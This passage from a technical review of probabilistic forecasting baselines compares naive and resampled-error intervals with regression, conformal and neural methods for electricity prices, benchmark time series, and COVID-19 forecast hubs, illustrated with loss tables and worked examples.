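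They then replaced the Gaussian errors with a combination of three other distributions around the regression forecasts. One came from conformal prediction. Another came from quantile regression, which estimates a separate linear equation for every percentile. The third came from isotonic distributional regression, which assumes only that a higher point forecast makes higher prices more likely. For comparison, they ran the Johnson's SU networks from the earlier study.

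| Average pinball loss | Naive, Gaussian errors | Regression, Gaussian errors | Regression, combined distributions | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019–20 | 3.488 | 1.408 | 1.310 | 1.342 |
| Germany, 2021 | 9.322 | 4.370 | 3.970 | 5.395 |
| Germany, 2022 | 25.064 | 10.878 | 10.199 | 13.375 |
| Germany, 2023 | 11.464 | 4.641 | 4.215 | 5.265 |
| Spain, 2019–20 | 2.065 | 1.018 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
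| Spain, 2021 | 7.201 | 4.166 | 3.832 | 4.627 |
| Spain, 2022 | 12.287 | 7.412 | 6.983 | 8.299 |
| Spain, 2023 | 8.806 | 4.735 | 4.369 | 4.379 |

In Germany in 2019–20, replacing the naive centre lowered the loss by 60%, from 3.488 to 1.408. Better distributions around the new centre lowered it by another 7%, to 1.310. The new centre therefore accounts for about 95% of the total improvement. Its share was 93–95% in the other German periods and 90–93% in Spain.

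This way of splitting the gain also counts the effect of narrower distributions as part of the centre's contribution. The regression makes smaller errors, so the standard deviation estimated from them is smaller and the Gaussian distribution is narrower, even though the method is the same. The other distributions can then add to the gain only by correcting the shape and adjusting the spread to the day's conditions.

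That correction matters more in the tails, as it did in the earlier example of changing volatility. For the 20 outer percentiles, the combined distributions reduced the loss by 17% in Germany in 2019–20 and by 15% in Spain, about twice the reduction over all percentiles.

The three distributions performed much less well individually than in combination. Isotonic regression had a slightly higher loss than Gaussian errors in Germany in each of the first three periods, and the conformal version had a higher loss in 2021 in both countries. Only quantile regression beat Gaussian errors in all eight cases. Combining the three helped because they were wrong in different ways.

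The regression improved on the naive centre by 40% to 51% in Spain and by 53% to 60% in Germany. The improvement was smaller in Spain mostly because the naive forecast did relatively better there. In 2022, the naive forecast's loss was 51% lower in Spain than in Germany, while the regression's was 32% lower.

### Past prices and outside information

The regression's advantage could come from better use of past prices or from outside information about demand, weather and fuel. Lipiecki and colleagues did not test the regression without the outside information, so their results cannot separate the two. In the model of series that return towards their mean, a method that uses only the past of the series can gain at most 29% over the naive forecast. The regression gained 60% in Germany in 2019–20, which suggests that better use of past prices does not explain all of its advantage.

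Even if better use of past prices had reduced the loss by the full 29%, the remaining loss would have had to fall by another 43%. But real prices have more structure than the model, which treats each hour separately. For example, yesterday evening's prices may help predict tomorrow morning's. The calculation makes it likely that outside information played a large role, but it doesn't measure how large.

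Uniejewski and Ziel give an example of how such information affects prices. Power stations with low running costs supply electricity first, and more expensive ones start up as demand rises. The price depends on residual demand, the demand that wind and solar power do not cover. In their example, a residual demand of 30 gigawatts leads to a price of 92 euros. If 30 gigawatts is only the middle of a range of possible values, the expected price is about 122 euros, because prices rise faster above the middle than they fall below it.

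So information about how uncertain the weather is can improve even a point forecast of the price. Uniejewski and Ziel gave German price models the official forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, along with quantiles around those forecasts, some of which they produced by historical simulation. This reduced the root mean square error of the price forecasts by up to 13%, and the extreme quantiles were the most useful inputs. In this case resampled errors improved the complex model that a naive forecast has to compete with.

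### The neural networks in the crisis

In 2019–20 the neural networks had a lower loss than the regression with Gaussian errors, by 5% in Germany and 3% in Spain. In Germany, their loss was 23% higher than the regression's in both 2021 and 2022. In Spain, it was 11% higher in 2021 and 12% higher in 2022. Over the full four and a half years, the regression was significantly better in both countries.

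A simple error distribution around a good point forecast thus beat a much more flexible distribution. In Germany in 2022, the networks no longer beat the regression, but their loss was still 47% below that of the Gaussian naive forecast, which repeats old prices.

Lipiecki and colleagues retrained the networks during the test but kept design choices, such as the number of neurons, that Marcjasz and colleagues had selected with German data from 2015 to 2018. Lipiecki and colleagues leave open whether making these choices again, which takes weeks of computing, would have helped. The setup somewhat favours the regression, because it has no comparable choices that can become outdated.

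Hanus and Baruník saw the same pattern with their own network, which doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. They trained it from scratch before each of the four periods and updated it daily. Its averaged forecasts had a loss of 13.475 in 2022, compared with 10.651 for a regression combined with quantile regression. Their explanation is that methods which need long training records adapt too slowly when a market changes suddenly. Two of the four regressions in the average use less than three months of data, which probably helped them follow the rise in prices.

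Combining different networks recovered part of the loss. In 2021 a single run of their network scored 5.800 and a single run of the Johnson's SU network scored 5.795. The average of the two forecasts scored 4.776, 18% lower, but the regression still scored better, at 4.189.

The apparent size of a gain also depends on how good the competing method is. For the 554 days up to the end of 2020, Marcjasz and colleagues reported a loss of 1.662 for the regression with quantile regression, and Lipiecki and colleagues reported 1.350 for a new version. The new version transforms the prices to reduce the effect of spikes and estimates the coefficients with a slower, more accurate method. Its 19% lower loss removed most of the lead that the networks had in the original study.

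The networks' loss rose from 1.304 to 1.342 even though the code was the same. Lipiecki and colleagues traced most of the difference to the data. The official wind and solar power forecasts they downloaded for 2015 to 2017 differed from those in the earlier study, typically by about 3% and in one hour by about 45%. The similar-day forecast uses only prices, so such revisions do not affect it.

### Historical simulation around better forecasts

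More recent studies also use resampled errors as a benchmark, but they add the errors to a good point forecast instead of a naive one. This benchmark is much harder to beat, because any further gain has to come from a better distribution or a better combination of point forecasts.

Lipiecki and Uniejewski trained 25 small neural networks to forecast German prices from 2020 to 2024. The networks had the same design and inputs and differed only because of randomness in training. Historical simulation added the errors from the past 364 days to the average of the 25 forecasts, separately for each hour.

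The method they propose, isotonic quantile regression averaging, predicts each percentile as a weighted sum of the 25 forecasts, with no negative weights. It can produce a wider distribution on days when the networks disagree. They also tested ordinary quantile regression, which allows negative weights.

| Average pinball loss | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.541 | 4.541 | 11.272 | 5.728 | 7.759 |
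| Conformal prediction | 1.547 | 4.529 | 11.314 | 5.697 | 7.774 |
| Quantile regression | 1.633 | 4.705 | 11.763 | 5.396 | 7.782 |
| Isotonic quantile regression | 1.521 | 4.225 | 11.014 | 5.134 | 7.482 |

The new method improved on historical simulation by 1% to 10%, though the difference was not significant in 2020. These gains are similar to those Lipiecki and colleagues found from better distributions, and far smaller than the 40% to 60% gains from a better centre.

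The improvement was again larger in the tails. Over the five years, the new method's average pinball loss was 13% lower than that of historical simulation at the ends of the 80% interval and 22% lower at the ends of the 98% interval. Historical simulation's 98% interval covered about the right share of outcomes, but its misses were unevenly divided between prices above and below the interval. Because historical simulation uses signed errors, this imbalance suggests that the errors shifted over time.

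Ordinary quantile regression was worse than historical simulation in four of the five years, although it uses more information. It estimates 26 coefficients for every percentile from 364 days of data. By the rough formula for estimation error, this raises the error variance by about 7% and the CRPS by about half that. The observed losses in those four years were up to 6% higher. Ruling out negative weights limits the estimation error, because the regression can no longer offset a large positive weight on one network with a negative weight on a nearly identical one.

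Historical simulation is also fast, taking about a millisecond to produce a day's forecasts. The isotonic method took about 20 seconds, and a similarly accurate version of quantile regression with the lasso took about ten minutes. Any of these is fast enough for a bidder who prepares one forecast each morning.

*From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions* (Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2026) used historical simulation as one of several benchmarks in Germany, Poland and New England. The test ran from the end of 2020 to the end of 2025. It started from grid operators' published forecasts, which are systematically too high or too low in many markets. Historical simulation corrects this bias automatically when it is constant.

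The most accurate method in that study was a regression that models the centre of the distribution, and in one version also the spread, as a function of temperature, weekday and recent demand. Chęć and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed the common statistical and machine-learning alternatives in all three markets. Unlike historical simulation, it can correct a bias that changes with the weather and widen the distribution on days when demand is hard to predict.

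## Naive intervals on 2,217 series and six benchmark datasets

Weather and demand forecasts give electricity price models a large advantage, but for most series a forecaster has only the past values. In *Report the Floor*, Manokhin compared conformal naive intervals with other methods that use only those values. The interval around the random-walk forecast beat many methods in the first experiment, which forecast 2,217 series one step ahead, but came last in the second, which forecast series from six datasets up to 30 steps ahead.

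### One step ahead

The 2,217 series come from nine public collections, and the time between measurements ranges from a minute to a day. The first 800 values of each series supply the initial errors. Each method then forecasts the next 300 values one at a time and can use every value it has already forecast. All intervals have a target coverage of 95%, and the measure is the interval score.

The table compares the conformal random-walk interval with 11 of its 19 competitors. NPTS (non-parametric time series) draws its forecasts from past values, favouring recent ones. SeasonalNPTS draws only from past values at the same point in the season, such as the same hour of the day.

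| Competitor | Series on which the random-walk interval scored better | Its score relative to the competitor's (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal quantiles of past values | 92% | 36% lower |
| Quantiles of past values | 90% | 42% lower |
| Conformal Seasonal Pools | 71% | 26% lower |
| SeasonalNPTS | 64% | 20% lower |
| Interval from past differences | 49% | equal |
| Quantile regression | 48% | 2% higher |
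| RCI (conformal, fixed errors) | 47% | 2% higher |
| NexCP (recent errors count more) | 39% | 6% higher |
| ACI (adjusts its level after each step) | 33% | 10% higher |
| AgACI (combines several versions of ACI) | 26% | 13% higher |
| SPCI (predicts the next error's quantiles) | 24% | 29% higher |

The random-walk interval clearly beat six methods, all of which rely on past values or on the value one season earlier. None centres its forecast on the latest observation, which is usually the most informative one for predicting a single step ahead. The seasonal version of the conformal interval has the same weakness and did much worse, beating SPCI on 2% of series and quantile regression on 9%.

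In the full results, ten of the 12 conformal or regression methods tested scored better than the random-walk interval on most series, and the other two were about equal to it. These results are less favourable to the random-walk interval than Manokhin's conclusion that only methods that track changes beat it, "not the bulk of the conformal toolkit".

The overall percentages also depend on the mix of series. Road sensors supply 1,069 of the 2,217 series, and one collection of 862 sensors makes up 39% of the total. The random-walk interval beat SPCI on only 4% of series in that collection, compared with about 37% of the other series. Without that collection, the share of series on which the random-walk interval beat Conformal Seasonal Pools would rise from 71% to about 80%.

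Manokhin gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 73% for the result against the pools. An interval this wide is what 2,217 independent series would give, but sensors on the same road network record the same rush hours and accidents, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The corpus also excludes series with fewer than 1,100 observations. A monthly series would need more than 90 years of data to be included, so the results provide little evidence about typical business series.

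The random-walk interval covered 91% of outcomes on average, four points below its 95% target. None of the competing methods covered more, and SPCI covered 89%. A change in volatility can explain the average shortfall, but having only 800 errors cannot. If errors are normal and their spread grows by 16% after the calibration window, a 95% interval covers 91%.

### The interval from past differences

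The even result against the interval from past differences could show whether the conformal adjustment helps, but *Report the Floor* does not define this competitor, which it lists among the classical baselines as NaiveDiffInterval. The paper refers readers to an archive for the analysis scripts, but the version Manokhin deposited in June 2026 lists only the PDF. Judging by its name, the method probably adds quantiles of past one-step changes to the last value. If it keeps the signs of the changes, it is the same as the bootstrapped naive forecast.

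Whatever the competitor's exact form, the conformal adjustment is negligible here, as it was for Uniejewski and Ziel's 364 errors. With 799 or more past changes, it moves the interval up by at most one rank, which widens it by about 0.5% for normal errors.

Using past changes instead of past values has a much larger effect. The interval from quantiles of past values did worse than the random-walk interval on 90% of the series, while the interval from past changes did about as well as the random-walk interval. Lee and Scholtes found the same contrast for exchange rates.

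### Methods that follow changing errors

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. It does so by changing the miss rate $\alpha_t$ for which it sets the next interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the intended miss rate, $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.0405. For normal errors this widens the next interval by 4.5%. It then takes 19 hits to return to the starting level, so the rate is stable when one outcome in 20 is a miss.

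Adding up the updates over $T$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{miss}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T} .$$

As long as $\alpha_t$ stays between 0 and 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) states this result under the same condition. The argument requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if volatility changes abruptly.

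However, the result concerns only the long run, and ACI covered 90% of outcomes in Manokhin's 300-step test. The result also does not limit the interval's width. After several misses, $\alpha_t$ can become so small that the conformal rank exceeds the number of past errors, which makes the interval infinite. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes an R package, reports infinite intervals from an adaptive method in some Australian electricity markets. A single infinite interval makes the average interval score infinite, although the median widths were similar to those of other methods.

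SPCI (sequential predictive conformal inference) goes further by fitting a model to past errors. As *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains, the model predicts the quantiles of the next error. It can therefore change the width of the interval after large errors, or move the interval up after mostly positive ones. That probably explains SPCI's lead on the road sensors, where the change over the next step depends strongly on the time of day.

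The conformal competitors also centred their intervals differently, using a regression on recent values, whereas the naive interval repeats the last value. Even so, most of their lead seems to come from adapting to the errors. RCI, which Manokhin counts among the simpler conformal methods, was only 2% better than the naive interval. SPCI's median lead of 29% corresponds to a skill score of 22%. In the earlier example with two levels of volatility, knowing the current level also lowered the interval score by 22%, without changing the centre.

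Other experiments confirm that following the errors can help, but the benefit varies widely. In *ResCP* (2025), SPCI's interval scores were 1% to 50% lower than those of plain split conformal intervals. On one dataset in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026), SPCI's score was 12% lower and NexCP's was 20% lower. Both papers propose other methods, so there was no incentive to favour SPCI or NexCP.

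The best method also depends on the data. In the Australian electricity markets, one adaptive method had the narrowest intervals on average in every region, but plain split conformal intervals had better interval scores in some regions. Adaptation has a clearer advantage when conditions drift. In a study of acidity forecasts at a wastewater plant (*Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications*, 2026), fixed intervals covered too few outcomes after conditions changed. Intervals updated at each step returned to close to 90% coverage and were only moderately wider.

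### Conformal Seasonal Pools

Conformal Seasonal Pools, which lost to the random-walk interval one step ahead, come from an earlier paper by the same researcher. Manokhin (2026), in *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, combines two ways of drawing a simulated outcome:

- With probability one half, the method draws a past value from the same point in the season, such as a past value at 3 p.m. for a forecast of 3 p.m. Recent values have a higher chance of selection.
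- Otherwise it draws a past error of the seasonal naive forecast, with its sign, and adds it to the new seasonal naive forecast. The errors come from the most recent half of the record.

Using only the second kind of draw would give a bootstrapped naive forecast. The adaptive version of the method lowers the share of past values to 30% when fewer than three are available and to zero when the series has no season.

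For the first quarter of year 4 in the quarterly example, the past first-quarter values are 20, 22 and 25. Adding the six most recent errors to the forecast of 25 gives 24, 24, 28, 29, 30 and 41. If we ignore the slight preference for recent values, the mixture of these two sets has a CRPS of 4.03 for sales of 31, compared with 2.20 for the bootstrapped forecast alone. For sales of 22, the scores are 1.69 and 4.45. The past values pull the distribution down because they come from a time when the firm was smaller, which makes the forecast worse if growth continues and better if it reverses.

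The advantage of mixing follows from the formula for the CRPS. If $F$ and $G$ are two predictive distributions, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}\bigl(\tfrac12 F + \tfrac12 G,\, y\bigr) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{CRPS}(G, y) - \tfrac14 \int \bigl(F(z) - G(z)\bigr)^2 dz .$$

An equal mixture is therefore never worse than the average of its two parts, and it gains more the further apart they are. Whether it also beats the better part depends on the series. In the earlier model, a share $\varphi$ of last season's deviation carries over to the next season. With a long record and equal weights on all past values, the CRPS compares with that of the bootstrapped naive forecast as follows:

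| $\varphi$ | Past values only | Equal mixture | Ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 124% higher | 25% higher | 2.5% lower |
| 0.5 | the same | 11% lower | 13% lower |
| 0 | 29% lower | 22% lower | 29% lower |

At $\varphi = 0.5$ the mixture is almost ideal, because its centre lies halfway between last season's value and the long-run mean. It beats the bootstrapped naive forecast when $\varphi$ is below about 0.72. The pools therefore suit series with a stable seasonal pattern and deviations that fade within a season. For series that wander, such as exchange rates, the past values should make the forecast worse, though the preference for recent values reduces this effect.

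The forecasting software company Nixtla has added the method to its StatsForecast library and tested its intervals on seven one-day forecasts for each of ten Portuguese electricity customers. The method's 95% intervals covered close to 95% of outcomes, while Gaussian intervals around the same seasonal naive forecast covered noticeably less. This appears to be the only outside test. It did not compare the method with a seasonal naive forecast that uses plain resampled errors, so it cannot show what the past values add.

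### Up to 30 steps ahead

Manokhin's second experiment used ten series from each of six datasets: electricity use, exchange rates, solar power, taxi trips, road traffic and Wikipedia page views. Forecasts ran 24 steps ahead for hourly data and 30 for daily data. Each method made five to seven forecasts per series, for a total of 380. The table gives each method's average CRPS rank, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), and the coverage of its 95% intervals.

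| Method | Average rank | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Seasonal Pools, adaptive | 3.49 | 89% |
| Conformal Seasonal Pools, fixed | 3.59 | 89% |
| SeasonalNPTS | 4.00 | 91% |
| DeepNPTS | 4.46 | 66% |
| Switching between the two naive forecasts | 4.61 | 84% |
| Conformal seasonal naive | 4.74 | 85% |
| NPTS | 5.37 | 95% |
| Conformal random walk | 5.74 | 76% |

Methods with better coverage again do not always rank higher. NPTS draws from the whole history and achieves exactly the nominal coverage, but its distributions are so wide that it ranks second to last.

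The random-walk forecast repeats one value for the whole horizon, which is a poor choice for data with a daily cycle. Its average rank was 7.2 on road traffic and 6.9 on electricity use. It ranked better on exchange rates, at 4.3, because repeating the last value is hard to improve on there. Even so, its intervals were a problem because they were based on one-step errors and not widened for longer horizons. If daily changes are uncorrelated and normal, such intervals cover only 28% of outcomes 30 days ahead and 44% on average over the 30 days. Neither experiment included intervals built directly from 30-step errors. The random-walk version therefore came last partly because of how Manokhin built its intervals.

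The comparison also doesn't show why the pools beat the conformal seasonal naive interval, which scored better in only 29% of forecasts. The pools include past values, but they also keep the signs of the errors, which the conformal version ignores. A bootstrapped seasonal naive forecast would have separated the two effects.

The pools beat SeasonalNPTS by a small margin. The first paper ranked six methods on the same forecasts, and a paired test found no significant difference in CRPS between the pools and SeasonalNPTS (p = 0.17). Manokhin reports much smaller p-values for other comparisons, such as $4 \times 10^{-10}$ against DeepNPTS. But the test treats all 380 forecasts as independent, although they come from 60 series and many cover the same dates.

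Manokhin devised the pools and ran both experiments, though the second paper plainly reports that the pools lose when forecasting one step ahead. Neither experiment included exponential smoothing or ARIMA with resampled errors. These classical model families also use only past values, but they can combine the latest level with a seasonal pattern, so they might well have beaten both naive versions.

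### DeepNPTS

DeepNPTS is a neural network from Amazon that, like NPTS, draws its forecasts from past values. It learns from many related series which past values to favour, rather than following a fixed rule. It was the only trained network in the second experiment, and its 95% intervals covered 66% of outcomes.

DeepNPTS's intervals covered 82% of the steps in the median forecast, but at most about 3% in the worst tenth of forecasts. The whole distribution was probably in the wrong place at times, since intervals that were all too narrow by the same factor would rarely fail this badly. A distribution can be misplaced when a series moves to a new level and the network keeps drawing values from the old one.

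DeepNPTS sometimes scored well despite its poor coverage. The pools beat it on five of the six datasets by CRPS, but on only three by the average pinball loss over the levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Over all forecasts, DeepNPTS had a slightly lower average pinball loss than the pools, at 0.388 compared with 0.405. Manokhin attributes the difference between the two measures to the tails, which these levels leave out.

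The test did not use DeepNPTS as intended. Manokhin trained a new network from scratch for each series, so it could not learn from related ones. The training schedule was the same for every dataset, with no tuning and no early stopping. The coverage of 66% therefore applies to this setup, and a network trained on hundreds of series together might do better. (Pretrained models take this idea much further.)

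The pools also had trouble with coverage, which averaged 89%. Manokhin writes that it was at or above 95% on every dataset, which cannot be right given that average. The abstract of *Report the Floor* contrasts the 66% coverage of DeepNPTS with 84–85% for the "trivial conformal floors" but omits the random-walk version, which covered 76%.

The simple methods have a clearer advantage in speed. All 380 forecasts took 16 seconds with the pools and two and a half hours with DeepNPTS on the same kind of processor. A graphics processor would reduce the gap but probably not close it.

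### Where the two naive forecasts cross

On the four hourly datasets, the random-walk version had the lower CRPS one step ahead and the seasonal version had the lower CRPS from two or three steps onwards. A simple model shows why they cross. Suppose a series consists of a fixed daily wave with amplitude $A$, plus deviations with variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ from one hour to the next. Averaged over the day, the mean squared error of the random-walk forecast $h$ hours ahead is

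$$A^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi h}{24}\right) + 2\,(1 - \rho^h) .$$

The first term is the movement of the daily wave since the last observation, and the second is the change in the deviation. The wave cancels out of the seasonal naive forecast's error, so that forecast's mean squared error is $2(1 - \rho^{24})$ at every horizon up to a day.

With $A^2 = 6$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the daily wave accounts for three-quarters of the variance of the series, and the root mean square errors are:

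| Hours ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.78 | 1.23 | 1.65 | 2.73 | 3.72 | 1.41 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

An hour ahead, the wave has hardly moved and most of the current deviation remains, so the last value is the more accurate forecast. By the third hour, the wave has moved enough that the seasonal forecast is more accurate. The difference in accuracy is largest after half a day and disappears after a full day, when both forecasts repeat the same observation.

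Manokhin's switching rule, ConformalNaive+, chooses between the two forecasts separately for each horizon. It works entirely from the past of the series:

1. Compute the median absolute error of the random-walk forecast at horizon $h$.
2. Compute the median absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast.
3. Use the random-walk forecast and its interval if the first median is no larger than the second. Otherwise use the seasonal ones.

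In the model above, the rule would use the random walk for the first two hours and the seasonal naive forecast from the third. On the four hourly datasets, the random-walk interval's coverage fell from 99% one step ahead to 64% in the middle of the day, while the rule kept coverage between 85% and 99%. But the rule's overall average rank, 4.61, was close to the 4.74 of the seasonal version alone, because the two forecasts differ only in the first few of 24 or 30 steps.

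The crossing point also depends on the time of day at which a forecast starts. The experiment did not vary this within an hourly series, because successive forecasts started 24 hours apart. In the model, forecasts that start at the daily peak cross between three and four hours ahead, because the wave is nearly flat there. Forecasts that start where the wave rises fastest cross between one and two hours ahead.

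The 99% coverage at the first step suggests that the forecasts started at a calm hour, since the same kind of interval covered only 91% in the first experiment. If they started at night, for instance, repeating the last value would be exactly right for solar power until sunrise. The rule takes its medians over all hours, so it doesn't account for the starting hour. Taking them only from past forecasts that started at the same hour would solve this problem, but would leave a twenty-fourth as many errors.

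## Forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza

Epidemic forecasters predict weekly counts of cases, hospital admissions or deaths, usually one to four weeks ahead. Their standard baseline is a random-walk forecast whose uncertainty comes from resampling past changes. More than a hundred models have been compared with it since 2020, and teams had to submit their forecasts before the outcomes were known.

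### The forecast hubs

A forecast hub is a public archive of forecasts that research groups, companies and agencies submit every week in one format. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The CDC also runs FluSight, an older forecasting challenge for influenza. In 2021 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started a similar COVID-19 hub for 32 countries.

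Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles, at levels from 0.01 to 0.99. These amount to a median and 11 central intervals (*The influence of ensemble size and composition*, 2026). Every week the hub also publishes an ensemble that combines the submitted forecasts, usually by taking the median of the models' values at each quantile level. If three models' 0.9 quantiles are 200, 230 and 600 deaths, the ensemble's is 230, so one extreme forecast has little effect.

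The hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines the interval scores of the $K = 11$ intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}(l_k,u_k;y)\right).$$

The WIS is twice the average pinball loss over the 23 quantiles, so it approximates the CRPS on its usual scale, unlike the losses in the electricity studies.

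### The hub baseline

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) write in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that the US hub's baseline is meant as a neutral reference. Its median is the latest weekly count, and its spread comes from past weekly changes. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026) uses the same baseline for West Nile virus and adds that the distribution of changes is "symmetrized", which means the sample contains each past change and its negative.

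Suppose the last four weekly counts were 100, 120, 150 and 140. The changes are 20, 30 and −10, and their negatives are −20, −30 and 10. Adding each of these six numbers to the latest count gives 110, 120, 130, 150, 160 and 170 as the possible values for next week, centred on 140.

For later weeks, the baseline draws one change per week and adds them up. Two weeks ahead, the possible values run from 80 to 200, and the 80% interval widens from 110–170 to 100–180. The baseline replaces negative simulated counts with zero, which leaves the median unchanged.

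*Introducing the flatline forecaster*, from the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a closely related method that takes the quantiles of past errors at each forecast horizon instead of adding up weekly changes.

### What the negatives add and remove

Including the negative of each past change keeps the median forecast at the latest count at every horizon, so the baseline predicts neither growth nor decline. This helps because the average of the raw changes is a poor guide to the direction of an epidemic. The changes add up to the last count minus the first, so their average stays positive throughout the first wave of a new disease, even after the peak, when counts are falling.

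Symmetrising the changes removes their direction, so the baseline treats steady growth as uncertainty. In the example, the raw changes have a mean of 13.3 and a standard deviation of 17.0, while the symmetrised changes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 21.6. The firm's growth widened the zero-mean Gaussian forecast in the same way.

The CRPS shows when this trade is worthwhile:

| Next week's count | Symmetrised changes | Raw changes |
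|---|---|---|
| 170 | 17.8 | 7.8 |
| 110 | 17.8 | 34.4 |

If these were the only two possible outcomes, the chance of a rise would have to be above 62.5% for the raw changes to have the lower expected score. A forecaster who can't predict the direction that well should include the negatives.

The baseline does worst during sustained exponential growth. Suppose counts have grown by 25% a week from the start of the record, most recently from 80 to 100 to 125. The next count will be about 156, a rise of 31, but the largest past change is 25. The baseline's highest possible value is therefore 150, and the outcome lies above the whole forecast distribution. The same happens at every horizon and every constant growth rate, because each new change is larger than all earlier ones. Using raw changes would give the same upper limit. Only a longer record that includes a bigger wave, or resampling on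 the log scale, would help.

The baseline also handles reporting errors poorly. Suppose a state reports 100, 100, 400 and 100 deaths over four weeks because it added a backlog of old deaths in the third. The forecast made after the third week is 400. A week later, four of the six symmetrised changes are 300 or −300, so the intervals stay much too wide for a while.

### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

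Cramer and colleagues evaluated weekly forecasts of reported deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 locations, including the country as a whole, states and territories. The evaluation compared 28 models that had submitted forecasts often enough to be included, among them the baseline and the ensemble.

Teams skipped some weeks and places, so a plain average of scores would favour a team that did not forecast during the winter surge. Cramer and colleagues therefore used a relative WIS. They compared each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made, took the geometric mean of each model's score ratios against all the others, and scaled the result so that the baseline scored 1.

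By this measure, 18 of the 27 competitors beat the baseline over the 50 states. The ensemble had the best score, 0.61, which is a skill of 39%. The table compares the ensemble with a few other models and gives the coverage of their 95% intervals in the last column.

| Model | Relative WIS | Relative mean absolute error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
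| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 34% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

Only three competitors had higher coverage than the baseline. As with electricity prices, the baseline's intervals were fairly reliable but much wider than necessary. Covid19Sim's point forecasts were 15% more accurate than the baseline's, but its intervals were so narrow that its overall score was slightly worse. It would have looked skilful if the baseline had been a naive point forecast with no distribution.

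The models' advantage over the baseline grew with the horizon. One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline, and the best average was 30% lower. Four weeks ahead, 19 models did, and the best average was 43% lower. These averages are not adjusted for missing forecasts. The advantage probably grew because nearly all the models used reported cases, which the baseline does not use. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so reported cases gave the models early information about deaths several weeks ahead.

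Other outside data were less clearly useful. Four of the seven individual models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less used data beyond cases, hospital admissions and deaths, such as people's movements. The hub collected finished forecasts and did not test models with and without each data source, so its results can't show how much any source contributed.

Some of the baseline's largest errors came from backlogs in the latest count, which most other models handled better. Teams might have gained a lot just by cleaning the data, but CEID-Walk, a random-walk model with simple handling of outliers, scored 1.00, the same as the baseline. Its 95% intervals covered only 78% of outcomes, which may have cancelled the benefit of handling outliers.

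### Performance when the trend changes

The ensemble beat the baseline in all 55 locations, but by very different amounts. Its relative WIS was 0.4 in New York and 0.9 in Vermont, where there were few deaths and therefore little trend to predict. At a four-week horizon, the ensemble beat the baseline in every week of the study, but at a one-week horizon it lost in three weeks.

Cramer and colleagues split the period into four phases, each with a wave of deaths. Only three individual models and the ensemble beat the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the phases.

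The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. A forecast that repeats the last value lags in the same way, and the models reduced this lag but did not remove it. The ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes in some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida.

Scoring only the weeks of a surge would be an unfair way to find the best model. A forecaster who predicts a surge every week will do well in those weeks, and the false alarms in other weeks won't be counted. Proper scores reward honest forecasts only when the choice of weeks doesn't depend on the outcome.

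### COVID-19 cases

Forecasters can use cases as an early indicator of deaths, but they have no equally good indicator for cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021. Most models beat the baseline overall, and ensembles did best. But coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

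The gain over the baseline was also smaller in an experiment with regional case rates. The best models in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (2021) improved on the hub-style baseline by about 20%, but by only about 10% at the longest horizons, whereas the gain for deaths had grown with the horizon. This difference fits the explanation that much of the skill in forecasting deaths comes from case counts, which are available weeks in advance.

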